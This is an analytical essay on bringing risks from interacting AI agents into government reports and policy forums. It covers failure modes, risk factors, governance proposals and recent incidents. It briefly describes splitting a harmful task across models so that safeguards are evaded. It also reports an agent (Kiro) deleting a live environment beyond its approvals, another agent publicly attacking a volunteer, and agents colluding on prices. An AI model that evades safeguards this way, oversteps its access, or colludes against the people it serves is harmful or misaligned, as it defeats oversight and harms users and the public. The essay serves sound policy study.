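# Bringing the risks of interacting AI agents into government reports and policy forums

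## Agents, forums and what counts as recognition

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and armed forces have started to use AI systems that recommend actions to commanders. As agents become more common, they interact with one another more often. Some researchers and foundations think these interactions create risks that studying one agent at a time would not reveal, and they have tried to get governments and international bodies to recognise those risks.

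Whether the effort to get these risks into government reports and policy forums has succeeded depends on what counts as recognition. A sentence in a scientific report and a fine are both responses from public bodies, but a company can ignore the sentence.

### What an AI agent is

A chatbot responds to its user's prompts, while an agent also responds to the results of its own actions, according to the Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned from the institute, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. For example, an agent asked to book a dentist's appointment might check the calendar, open the clinic's booking page, find Tuesday full and try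 Thursday.

Most new agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by processing very large amounts of writing. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, turns that text into clicks, payments or database queries and passes the results back to the model. The harness can also pause the agent at set points until a person approves the next action. An agent's freedom is therefore partly a design choice, and two companies can build a cautious agent and a reckless one on the same model.

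An agent does not need a language model. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also have loops of this kind. Older programs matter here because regulators and courts dealt with automated traders and price-setters long before language models could use a web browser, and much of the law that might apply to agents developed in response to those programs.

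People who study AI agents write that the agents "negotiate", "compete" or "collude". Reid and colleagues use such words for patterns of behaviour and their effects, and say they do not mean to imply human-like understanding or intent. That convention is sensible for engineers, but it causes trouble for lawyers because some legal rules depend on what somebody intended or agreed to.

### How agents come to meet

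A multi-agent system is a setting in which two or more AI agents affect one another, whether or not one party controls them all. Reid and colleagues count any channel of influence, including direct messages and files that both agents read and edit.

The simplest case is a team of agents inside one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reviewing research literature in which a lead agent divides the question among several subordinate agents, which search at the same time. Agents inside one company can also interact by accident. If two colleagues' scheduling assistants share a calendar, they may repeatedly move the same meeting back and forth.

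Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, gives the example of a business's agent placing a purchase order with a supplier's agent. This is a cross-provider interaction, meaning contact between agents that different organisations built or run. No one sees the whole exchange, because each firm has only its own agent's records.

Agents in a shared market can affect one another without dealing with each other directly or exchanging messages. Two online shops might sell the same kettle, each using an agent to set the price. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, gives an example of what can follow, in which one agent adds a dollar, the other matches the rise instead of undercutting it, and both keep raising their prices.

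The most serious case is when agents act for opposing states. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists advising commanders in battle among the tasks that groups of advanced agents already perform. A more everyday example would be two neighbouring countries that each use an agent to plan coastguard patrols. If one agent recommends an extra ship near the boundary, the other might treat that ship as a warning sign and recommend two.

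Interaction between AI agents seems to be less common than the talk about agents suggests, at least in Australia in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose. Coding tools that start helper agents were the main exception. Where customer-service systems did combine several agents, one usually handed the whole conversation to the next, with little back-and-forth in which anything could go wrong. The sample was small (they thank ten practitioners by name), and they call it a snapshot. They also report that consumers' own agents, which no company's risk department has approved, have begun to turn up as "users" of customer services. A firm may therefore already be part of a multi-agent system it never planned.

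### What a test of one agent leaves out

A developer who tests an agent alone learns how it behaves when nothing around it is adapting to it. When two agents interact, each one's behaviour depends on the other's, so the pair can settle into a pattern that neither would show alone, like the climbing kettle price. "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents," said Tiberio Caetano, the Gradient Institute's chief scientist, in a news item from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

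People dispute whether the resulting failures are new, and the department's own summary supports both views. One heading announces "an entirely new set of risks". Elsewhere the department writes that none of the failures is entirely new, and that agents make them faster, larger and harder for people to catch in time. The second statement is easier to defend, because bad-faith bargaining, parallel pricing and the overuse of shared resources all have long human histories, and the law already deals with some of them. But Reid and colleagues do identify real differences. A company can run thousands of copies of one agent, so a single flaw can appear thousands of times at once, which has no parallel in a workforce of separate people. The prospect of dismissal also does not deter software. Much of the later disagreement between campaigners and officials is about whether laws that assume human speed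 and human numbers still work when agents act faster and in greater numbers.

This also became a matter for governments because some groups of agents are beyond any one company's control. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by who has authority over them. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may put agents into a shared environment under common rules, somewhat as two countries' air traffic controllers handle a flight from Sydney to Singapore. Or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company can test and correct its own team of agents, but it cannot by itself create a register of whom each agent on the internet works for, or watch a whole market for suspicious price movements. Contracts and platform rules can fill part of the gap, and a sceptic would want to see them tried first.

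### The kinds of forum

*Scientific assessments* collect research and weigh it for governments. The International AI Safety Report, written by Bengio and colleagues, originated at a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. It contains no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the panel. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write reports that are to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), calls the panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory". Such assessments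 can give a subject standing and officials something to cite, but they cannot oblige anyone to act. The UN panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, whose co-chairs draft a summary.

*Safety institutes* are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. They can commission work, publish guidance and, where companies let them, examine models that outsiders cannot, but most cannot regulate companies or order them to change a product. The study by Reid and colleagues was the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, and its opening pages include a notice that it does not commit the government to any particular course of action. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles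 for testing and deployment.

*Standards bodies* bring together engineers, companies and officials to write technical specifications, for example for how an agent proves whom it is acting for. A standard is voluntary until something makes it binding, such as a contract, a government's purchasing conditions or a law that refers to it. It can then have more practical effect than a vague statute. The work is slow, and firms that can afford to send staff to the meetings tend to shape the result.

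*Regulators* can write detailed rules, demand information, inspect and fine, but they can do very little outside the powers a legislature has given them. A financial regulator may be able to make a bank test its trading programs but have no say over a shop's pricing agent, even if the two programs fail in the same way. Borders cause a similar problem, because agents from three countries may meet in a marketplace run by a company in a fourth.

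*Courts and competition authorities* work mainly on particular cases, usually after the event. An authority investigates and, depending on the country, either decides the case itself or takes it to a court. The outcome binds the parties and often guides later cases, so one judgment about a pricing program could change what thousands of sellers do. But a court has to wait for someone to bring a case and then apply existing law. Competition law in most places asks whether sellers agreed, or at least coordinated knowingly, which is a hard question to apply to the two kettle agents because they never communicated.

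*Arms-control talks* are negotiations between states about weapons and military conduct. Some risks can only be addressed through such talks, because no domestic regulator has authority over another country's armed forces. The talks can produce anything from political declarations to treaties, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Many proceed by consensus, so a few governments can hold up the rest. If a state breaks its commitments, enforcement is left to other states.

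The General Assembly confined the UN panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain, so the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 leaves out military AI (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Researchers may see a price spiral between shops and an arms spiral between states as related problems, but different institutions handle them. Anyone who wants both on the agenda has to make the case at least twice, to different people.

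### Five levels of recognition

No official scale exists for comparing what such different bodies do. The five levels below are meant only for that comparison, and no government has adopted them. The invented examples all concern one port, where shipping companies' AI agents book berths and sometimes get stuck repeatedly cancelling and rebooking in response to each other.

| Level | What the forum has done | Invented example |
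|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Named the risk, with little or no explanation | A national academy notes, in one sentence of its yearly review of AI, that booking agents could disrupt a port |
| Analysed | Explained how the harm comes about and weighed the evidence | The transport ministry simulates forty companies' agents and publishes a study of how the spiral starts and how often |
| Advised on | Recommended that somebody do something, without obliging them | A safety institute recommends that companies test their agents against other companies' agents |
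| Required by rule | Imposed a binding duty that covers the interaction | A port regulation caps each company at ten cancellations an hour |
| Enforced | Applied the duty to an actual case | The port authority fines a company whose agent cancelled 300 bookings in one hour |

Analysis and advice are harder to separate than the table suggests. On 10 August 2026 the Australian government published two documents about the same research. Reid and colleagues list controls that an organisation might choose from, without prescribing any. Solomon, writing for the National AI Centre, tells organisations to evaluate their agents together as a system and to agree rules with other organisations before their agents interact. The study is analysis and the article is advice, though a busy reader could easily take them for the same thing. Voluntary codes are harder to classify. The European Union has one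 for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Following the code is a way to show compliance with a law. The code itself counts as advice, and any duty comes from the law.

Mentioning a risk in a report gives nobody a task, as a policy would. The UN panel's preliminary report, for example, has one sentence on the miscoordination, conflict and collusion that can arise when several agents interact. The sentence cites Hammond and colleagues and appears in a passage on why agents are difficult to test. The report also states that it does not represent the views of the United Nations. An official who wants to commission a study can still cite the sentence, which may well be why campaigners work for such mentions. But no ministry has to respond to it, and nobody may act on it for years.

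Also, not every forum passes through all the levels in order. A scientific assessment with no mandate to make recommendations can go no further than analysis, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for stopping there. A court may go straight to enforcement without having published anything on AI agents.

A rule also doesn't prove that anybody campaigned for it. Legislators write laws broadly, and a law against price-fixing applies to sellers whatever tools they use. Financial regulators had rules for automated trading, prompted by concerns about disorderly markets, years before Hammond and colleagues published their report. If such a rule covers the way agents interact, the risk counts as required by rule, but researchers who warned of it in 2025 get no credit without other evidence, such as a submission that the drafters cite or wording that changed between a draft and the final text.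 The absence of a new rule is just as ambiguous, because officials may have overlooked the problem or may have considered it and decided that existing law is enough.

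## Defining the risks: the 2025 report on multi-agent risks

The UN panel and several research groups have adopted the terms miscoordination, conflict and collusion from the report by Hammond and colleagues. The report is the closest thing to a founding text for campaigners on interacting agents.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, published the report on 19 February 2025. The organisers had discussed the idea in 2023 with members of the British government body that is now the AI Security Institute, though British officials don't seem to have commissioned the report. Some of the case studies came out of a hackathon that the foundation ran with Apart Research that year. In *New Report*, the foundation's launch announcement, research director Lewis Hammond offered the work as a basis for policymakers.

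Hammond led a group of 44 authors. Some worked at universities such as Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, and others at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. According to a note on the title page, the authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers do not necessarily endorse the report.

The ideas are older than the report. In 2019 David Manheim described how several systems can fail together when each optimises too hard for an imperfect measure of success. In 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues described cooperative AI, a research field that studies how to build systems that help people and machines cooperate. That year Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, wrote an agenda on cooperation and conflict in a world with very powerful AI. He later helped to organise the 2025 report. The earlier agendas mostly listed research questions or the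 skills that cooperative agents would need, whereas Hammond and colleagues wanted to describe how harm comes about. They also added collusion, which is cooperation that ought not to happen. They left out any risk that a single system could cause in much the same way, and they acknowledge that they almost entirely neglected the benefits of interacting agents.

### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for them. Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people do not want them to. If the agents' goals are completely opposed, one can gain only what the other loses, so they have no opportunity for cooperation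 to miss.

Miscoordination is easiest to see in a small table. Suppose two of a hospital's delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor. Each can move to its own left or right. The numbers show how well each outcome serves robot A's task and then robot B's.

| | B moves left | B moves right |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A moves right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The robots' interests never conflict, but if each picks a side at random, they block each other half the time. If one manufacturer trained A to always keep left and another trained B to always keep right, they block each other every time, although neither would block a robot from its own manufacturer. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate or doing so takes too many resources.

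The 2025 report uses "conflict" more broadly than most people would. The term covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another, including war and overfishing. One of the report's smaller examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose two people have such assistants, A and B. The first number now records how well the evening turns out for A's user, and the second records the same for B's.

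| | B books one table | B books every table |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one table** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A books every table** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A's user gets one more point if A books everything (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Two assistants that serve their users faithfully therefore leave them with 1 point each, when each could have had 3. If A books everything and B books one table, A's user gets 4 and B's gets nothing. Oddly, this does not count as conflict under the definition, because every outcome that is better for B's user is worse for A's. The category covers only waste, so an objection to unfairness needs a separate argument.

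A small rule can change the result without retraining the assistants. If the restaurants impose a 2-point penalty on anyone who books everything, A's user gets 2 instead of 4, or −1 instead of 1, and booking one table becomes the better choice in both cases.

The restaurant numbers can also describe collusion if "books one table" becomes "keeps the kettle price high" and "books every table" becomes "undercuts the other shop". Two pricing agents that reach 3, 3 have cooperated as well as two considerate booking assistants, but their customers pay higher prices. The table doesn't show the effect on other people, so a regulator has to consider them to tell good cooperation from bad. Hammond and colleagues add that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as agents improve, because more capable agents can act more effectively on the incentives that cause them.

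### Seven conditions that make failure likelier

Hammond and colleagues also list seven "risk factors", which can lead to more than one kind of failure. They say the list is incomplete and its items overlap.

*Information asymmetries* exist when one agent knows something that another does not. Suppose a seller's agent has spare cargo space that costs nothing to provide. It knows that 70 per cent of buyers would pay up to 100 dollars and the rest only 60, but it cannot tell which buyers are which. Asking 60 always brings in 60, while asking 100 brings in 70 on average. The agent therefore asks 100, as a more capable one would, and 30 per cent of buyers leave without a deal that would have benefited both sides.

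*Selection pressures* work through the choices of developers and customers. If they keep whichever agent finishes furthest ahead of its rivals, an agent that gives up one point to make a rival lose two will do well. Spiteful agents may then spread without anyone intending it.

*Emergent agency* means goals or abilities that a group has but none of its members has alone. For example, one tool might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third synthesise chemicals. Together they could design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Hammond and colleagues concede that this factor is quite speculative, and it is the only one for which they have no case study. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses the underlying question of when it makes sense to treat a group of agents as a single agent.

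*Multi-agent security* concerns attacks that only work when there are several agents. For example, an attacker can split a harmful task into pieces, give the difficult but innocent-looking pieces to a capable model with strict safeguards, and give the openly harmful ones to a weaker model that will not refuse them.

*Network effects* arise from how agents connect to one another. Suppose a chain of agents passes a report along, and each agent keeps any given fact intact 95 per cent of the time. After eight handovers, the fact survives with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. Someone who tested a single agent would find a 5 per cent error rate and might reasonably accept it. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) has a related example, in which agents that would not spread a falsehood independently amplify one as a group.

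Many agents also run on the same few models, because only well-funded companies can train the most advanced ones. If ten hospitals use scheduling agents that each fail on one day in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, all ten will fail on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days. If the agents all use one model and a single flaw in it causes the failures, they will all fail together on one day in a hundred. Each hospital's failure rate is the same in both cases, so none could notice the difference from its own records. Connections between agents can also change suddenly. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a developer's update that inadvertently connects or disconnects a vast number of agents. Inspecting the biggest agents would not necessarily help. They note that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid aren't always the largest or most heavily loaded.

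*Destabilising dynamics* arise when agents keep adjusting to one another. Suppose two advertisers' agents are bidding for the same slot. Agent A always bids 1.2 times B's last bid, and B bids 1.1 times A's. Each full round multiplies the price by 1.32, so a slot that starts at one dollar costs about 16 dollars after ten rounds. If B instead bid only 0.8 times A's last bid, each round would multiply the price by 0.96, and the price would slowly fall. Agent A follows the same rule in both cases, so even a tester who knew everything about it couldn't say whether it was safe without knowing which agents it would meet.

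Real advertisers set budgets, which would stop this spiral. The larger worry is speed, because competition pushes firms towards agents that act faster than anyone can supervise. Learning can also become unstable when agents interact. One common learning method reliably settles on the best behaviour when a single agent uses it, but can keep cycling through behaviours when several do. In mathematical models, chaos can become normal as the number of agents grows, so that tiny initial differences lead to completely different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had seen such chaos in the leading AI systems of early 2025. They add that most of the research uses small, abstract games with simple learners. They suggest remedies such as forced pauses, a return to earlier behaviour when a system passes a threshold, and staggered updates so that agents do not all change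 at once.

*Commitment and trust* is the factor whose remedy, the ability to make credible commitments, can itself cause harm. An agent commits itself when it makes backing out impossible or strongly against its own interests, and the commitment is credible if others believe it. The two restaurant assistants would both do better if each could promise to book one table and prove that it would keep the promise. Unlike a person, who can't choose to forget, an AI system could commit to deleting a secret once a negotiation ends. Agents could also in theory read each other's code before making a deal, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no practical use of this.

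The same ability makes threats more effective. Victims of ransomware will be more willing to pay if the attacker can prove that payment will bring their files back. Commitments can also conflict. Suppose two companies' agents negotiate over a joint project, and each tries to force the other to give way by committing itself to a demand for 70 per cent of the profit. The demands add up to 140 per cent and neither agent can back down, so a profitable project falls through. Some researchers call the rush to commit before the other side does a "commitment race".

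Human oversight can also make an agent's commitments less credible, because in some cases other parties will believe a commitment only to the extent that no person can cancel it. A company that wants others to believe its promises or threats then has a reason to remove the supervision that a regulator would probably want to require. Hammond and colleagues would limit the areas in which agents may make binding commitments, and would like agents to be able to renegotiate when circumstances change. This seems sensible, but the tension remains, since others have less reason to trust a promise that the agent can reopen.

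### What governments would have to do

The governance part of the report contains seven proposals. According to the list of authors' roles, six people wrote that part with guidance from four others.

Supporting research is the easiest step for a government to start, because it could fund studies, offer prizes or build shared facilities without passing a law. But researchers cannot yet describe the specific chains of events that would lead to most of these harms, so some of the money would go towards finding out what to study.

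Testing agents together takes more organising, because developers would have to let their agents interact before release, and they may worry about exposing commercial secrets. Hammond and colleagues think governments could help bring developers together, for example through safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They acknowledge that tests of single models already have serious weaknesses, and adding more agents makes these no easier to fix. Test questions leak into training data, and a good score may be a poor guide to behaviour in the real world.

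A government would encourage or oblige companies to document what their products depend on. "Ecosystem graphs" would map how datasets, models and products rely on one another, and "reward reports" would track agents that continue to learn after release. Hammond and colleagues call awareness of these dependencies a first step and mention no particular obstacle. That may be optimistic, because some firms will regard their supplier lists as confidential.

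Infrastructure for agents includes identifiers that show whom an agent belongs to, secure ways for agents to communicate, and the ability to undo an agent's actions. Companies will build some of this on their own, because agents that can communicate are worth more to customers. They have less reason to pay for incident reporting and monitoring, and Hammond and colleagues see a case for government support for both. Governments might also need to set minimum standards so that customers can switch providers.

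The restaurant game shows why identifiers could matter. Suppose the two assistants may meet again, and each books one table for as long as the other does, but books everything from then on after a single breach. If *p* is the chance of each further meeting, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, while a breach is worth 4 once and 1 at each later meeting, or 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in total. Cooperating is worth more when *p* is above one third, so nobody has to impose a fee. But this works only if the assistants can recognise each other, because an assistant that can return under a new name escapes the punishment.

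Restrictions on development and deployment would need legislation or binding standards in most countries. A government might discourage training that rewards deception, insist that people can shut an agent down, or require automatic halts like those on stock exchanges. Hammond and colleagues say it remains unclear what the restrictions should contain and where they would be feasible. Once a developer has released an agent for anyone to download, it is hard to recall. The companies, data and users are also spread across many countries, and international coordination on AI has been slow.

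Legislators or courts would have to settle who is liable for harm that nobody intended. Legal responsibility often depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected what an agent did, neither may be liable, and there are few court decisions on what they should expect. It is also hard to divide responsibility among the owners of several agents. For this, Hammond and colleagues point to an existing doctrine, joint and several liability, which helps only once a court has found somebody responsible. It lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who then settle up among themselves.

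Under the last proposal, societal resilience, governments would look for processes that work only because people are slow and few. Banks, for example, rely on most customers not moving their savings whenever a rival offers a slightly better rate, so assistants that switched accounts automatically could start a bank run. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of public bodies that can cope with comments and applications because each one takes time to write. Such processes are hard to identify before they fail.

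Research support and joint testing are the most developed of the seven, and officials in many countries could begin both under existing powers. The others are closer to an agenda than to draft policy, and none specifies a regulator or includes wording for a rule.

### Whether aligning each agent is enough

Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous outcomes together. They define alignment as an AI system acting according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Much of the case for treating these risks separately rests on this argument, which appears under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough".

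The claim is correct about what is possible, as the restaurant example proves. Both assistants did what was best for their users, and both users had a worse evening. A critic could reply that an assistant that hoards tables isn't really aligned, because a decent assistant would consider the other diners. Hammond and colleagues know that some writers use "aligned" in this broader sense, but they choose the narrower one. The choice matters because, under the broader definition, many examples of conflict become ordinary alignment failures, and the claim becomes much weaker.

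Even when agents mean well, the risk remains in two kinds of case. In the first, agents share a good goal but still get in each other's way, like the hospital robots that block the corridor. In the second, well-meaning agents have to deal with others that are not. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that go on come home with all the fish. Unless something changes, fewer boats will turn back next time. Making the ninety captains more conscientious would not help, but a harbourmaster who fined the other ten might.

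*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an agent as a language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run programs, and calls it unsafe if it ever requests a dangerous one. The paper concludes that agents that are provably safe alone can still be unsafe as a group. This formal result rules out a general guarantee that safe agents form a safe group, but it doesn't measure how often such groups are unsafe in practice.

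The experimental evidence suggests only that current safety training does not reliably carry over from one agent to a group. Großmann reviews four studies from 2026 in which groups of agents behaved in ways one would not expect from their individual training or goals, but he notes that none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. For an official deciding what to test, this narrower finding is probably more useful anyway. There is little other work to draw on. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares the AI safety and AI ethics literatures, found only six papers that connect the two fields on this subject, fewer than for any other shared theme.

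Work on single agents is still useful. Bariach and Law accept that making individual agents safer is likely to make the whole system safer. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) want a greater shift than most towards system-wide monitoring, incentives and sanctions, but they too present this as a complement to training each model well.

### Objections and replies

Some sceptics would say that a group of agents is simply a larger agent, which developers can test like any other system, so there is no separate subject. This works fairly well for a company's own team of agents, but when agents from different providers interact, nobody has the whole group available to test. Großmann's more basic reply is that if the group needs its own test, the safety of its members has not carried over to it. He thinks the group's safety likewise does not carry over to the society around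 it. A sceptic could fairly answer that this is true of every technology. Aviation regulators have dealt with it by certifying individual aircraft and also having controllers manage the traffic, and there is no obvious reason why AI should need only one of the two.

The objection that real deployments are rare was strong in early 2025. Hammond and colleagues said that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, and the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote at the launch that most of the dynamics in the report had not yet emerged. The reply at the time was a forecast that this would soon change, and there is now some evidence for that forecast. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams in which several people each have their own agent, reports that such settings are becoming more common. The agents share computing clusters and the queues through which programmers submit code changes, and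 several people's agents can add items to one food-delivery order. The study also cites a projection that a single coding agent, Claude Code, would write more than 20 per cent of public changes on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026. That figure measures how much agents write, so it is weak evidence of how often they affect one another.

These findings are compatible with the Australian consultations by Reid and colleagues, in which companies rarely connected agents on purpose, because agents that share a queue interact whether or not anyone planned it. The objection that agents rarely interact is therefore weaker than it was, at least for software development. It still applies to more dramatic scenarios, such as long negotiations between companies' agents with no person involved.

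A related objection is that new forms of governance are premature. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, consider the worry that rules reaching beyond individual models would spread resources thinly and create a patchwork. They concede that not all of their ideas can be implemented now, but argue that waiting for the present approach to fail would leave everyone unprepared. They cite the 2025 report to support the point that testing a model in isolation cannot reveal miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Their support for the report is not entirely independent, since one of them, Sébastien Krier, advised on it and another, Dafoe, was first author of the 2020 paper behind it. Their argument is strongest for measures that need few resources to prepare, such as joint tests, and much weaker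 as a reason to license companies or restrict agents before anyone can say which agents are dangerous.

Perhaps the most practical objection is that the categories are too broad to regulate. "Conflict" covers wars, lawsuits and double-booked restaurants, and no legislature could sensibly write one rule for all three. A law against collusion would have to separate harmful cooperation from useful cooperation. *Institutional AI* (2026), a companion to the paper by Pierucci and colleagues that deals with collusion in simulated markets, lists this as an open challenge, along with attributing behaviour to a particular agent. The paper also contains a partial reply, which is that the risk factors can be narrower targets than the failure modes. Public logs could reduce information asymmetries, and commitment problems might call for explicit escalation steps that an auditor can check.

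The objection is largely right about the three failure modes, which work better for spotting problems than as legal definitions. It is less convincing about the risk factors. A rule against "destabilising dynamics" would be unworkable, but a cap on how many times an hour an agent may cancel a booking would be fairly easy to write and enforce.

### How a label sends a risk to a forum

The categories make poor legal definitions, but they affect who deals with a problem. When the port's booking agents get stuck cancelling and rebooking berths, for example, officials could reasonably describe the episode in several ways, each of which points to a different institution.

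| Label | What officials would think has gone wrong | Who would probably handle it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Every company wants a workable timetable, but their agents follow different booking conventions | A standards body | A common booking protocol |
| Conflict | Each company gains by holding spare berths at the others' expense | The port authority or a transport regulator | A fee or a limit on cancellations |
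| Collusion | The established companies' agents keep a newcomer out | A competition authority | An investigation and possibly a fine |
| Destabilising dynamics | The agents react to one another faster than staff can follow | The port operator or a safety regulator | An automatic pause |
| Multi-agent security | An outsider is provoking the cancellations | A cybersecurity agency | Tighter control over who can connect |

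The differences follow from the payoff tables. Once everybody knows the convention for passing in a corridor, no robot gains by breaking it, so a voluntary standard may be enough. A voluntary standard would do little in the restaurant case because each assistant gains by ignoring it, so somebody with authority has to change the payoffs. When agents have cooperated at customers' expense, the authority has to break up the cooperation.

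The label also determines how much power the responsible body has. A competition authority, unlike a standards body, can fine companies, while conflict between two armed forces would fall to arms-control talks. Campaigners have some reason to choose the label that leads to the strongest institution, even if another describes the problem more accurately. But if the label fits poorly, the institution may decide the matter is outside its powers.

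Some risks don't fit any of the labels in the table. If every shipping company's agent runs on the same model and a flaw in that model causes all of them to cancel at once, the companies have not colluded, and the port authority can't repair the model. Only its developer can do that, and the law on general-purpose AI models determines whether any regulator can require it to.

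## Showing the risks with present-day incidents and experiments

Officials need to be convinced that a risk is real before their institution will act on it, and payoff tables rarely convince them. Campaigners rely instead on analogies, accounts of incidents and laboratory results. By late 2026 they had many more incidents and results to choose from than Hammond and colleagues had in early 2025, though not all of them support the campaigners' case.

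### A picture an official can use

In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), both on the staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation, compare an AI agent to the Grande Tianjin, a car carrier on its first voyage from China to Europe. The ship passes through several jurisdictions and adjusts its course to the tracked routes of other vessels. It can do this because ships broadcast their position, speed and ownership, whereas most agents are virtually invisible. The comparison leads to measures that a government could set up, such as a register of AI models, a unique identifier for each system and a central place to report incidents.

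The shipping analogy fits some risks much better than others. Two captains on a collision course share the goal of avoiding a collision, as do the hospital robots in the corridor, so tracking and a shared rule solve most of the problem. Two pricing agents that keep kettles expensive don't share the authorities' goal, and knowing who owns them would not make them compete. Unlike ships, agents can also copy themselves. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz accept that shipping is simpler than interacting agents, but an official who took the analogy literally might build a good identification system and do nothing about collusion.

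An incident is usually more persuasive than an experiment because somebody has already suffered harm. But it supports a rule about interacting agents only if their interaction contributed to that harm.

### The one-agent test

For any case, it is useful to ask whether the harm would have happened with one agent alone. One can check this by removing the other agents and keeping the task, tools and permissions the same. If the harm still occurs, the developer or user can address it by testing that agent better or restricting what it can access.

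When an incident involves many agents, it is fairer to compare them with the same number of isolated agents than with a single agent, because a larger group is more likely to include one that misbehaves even if no agent influences another. Suppose an isolated agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a system that it should leave alone. If a company runs 1,200 of these agents with no contact between them, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. A tester who ran one agent once would almost certainly have missed the problem.

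The agents should also have the same computing budget whether they work together or separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments with groups of the company's Claude models, includes a search for security flaws in open-source software. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws, against 21 for agents that worked separately. But the group processed 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and the separate agents only 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were also outside the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within that code, the group and the separate agents found roughly the same number of flaws per token.

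Outsiders can seldom rerun a real incident this way, so the test often gives a judgement instead of a measurement. Some harms would also have happened with a single agent, but on a smaller scale.

### Applying the test to recent incidents

In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted part of a live system at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account, and a spokesperson quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. TechTarget reports that, according to the company, the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

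On either account, a single agent had too much access, and no other agent played a part. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, an engineer's change would typically have needed a colleague's approval, but Kiro's went through without one. A company can fix that without considering how agents interact. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, use the case fairly, as an example of what one agent can do. They pair it with an agent that wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Either case would be weak evidence for rules on multi-agent systems, although the plural "agents" in the common phrase "incidents involving AI agents" makes it easy to include them.

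Moltbook looks like a better candidate, because agents with many different owners interacted there. It is a social network on which AI agents post and comment while people mostly watch, and in early 2026 it advertised 1.5 million autonomous agents. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each (Roytburg, 2026). The Decoder attributes the high comment counts to a built-in mechanism that made each agent reread and comment on the same posts every 30 minutes. People could also post through agents' accounts, so it is unclear how much of the conversation was between agents.

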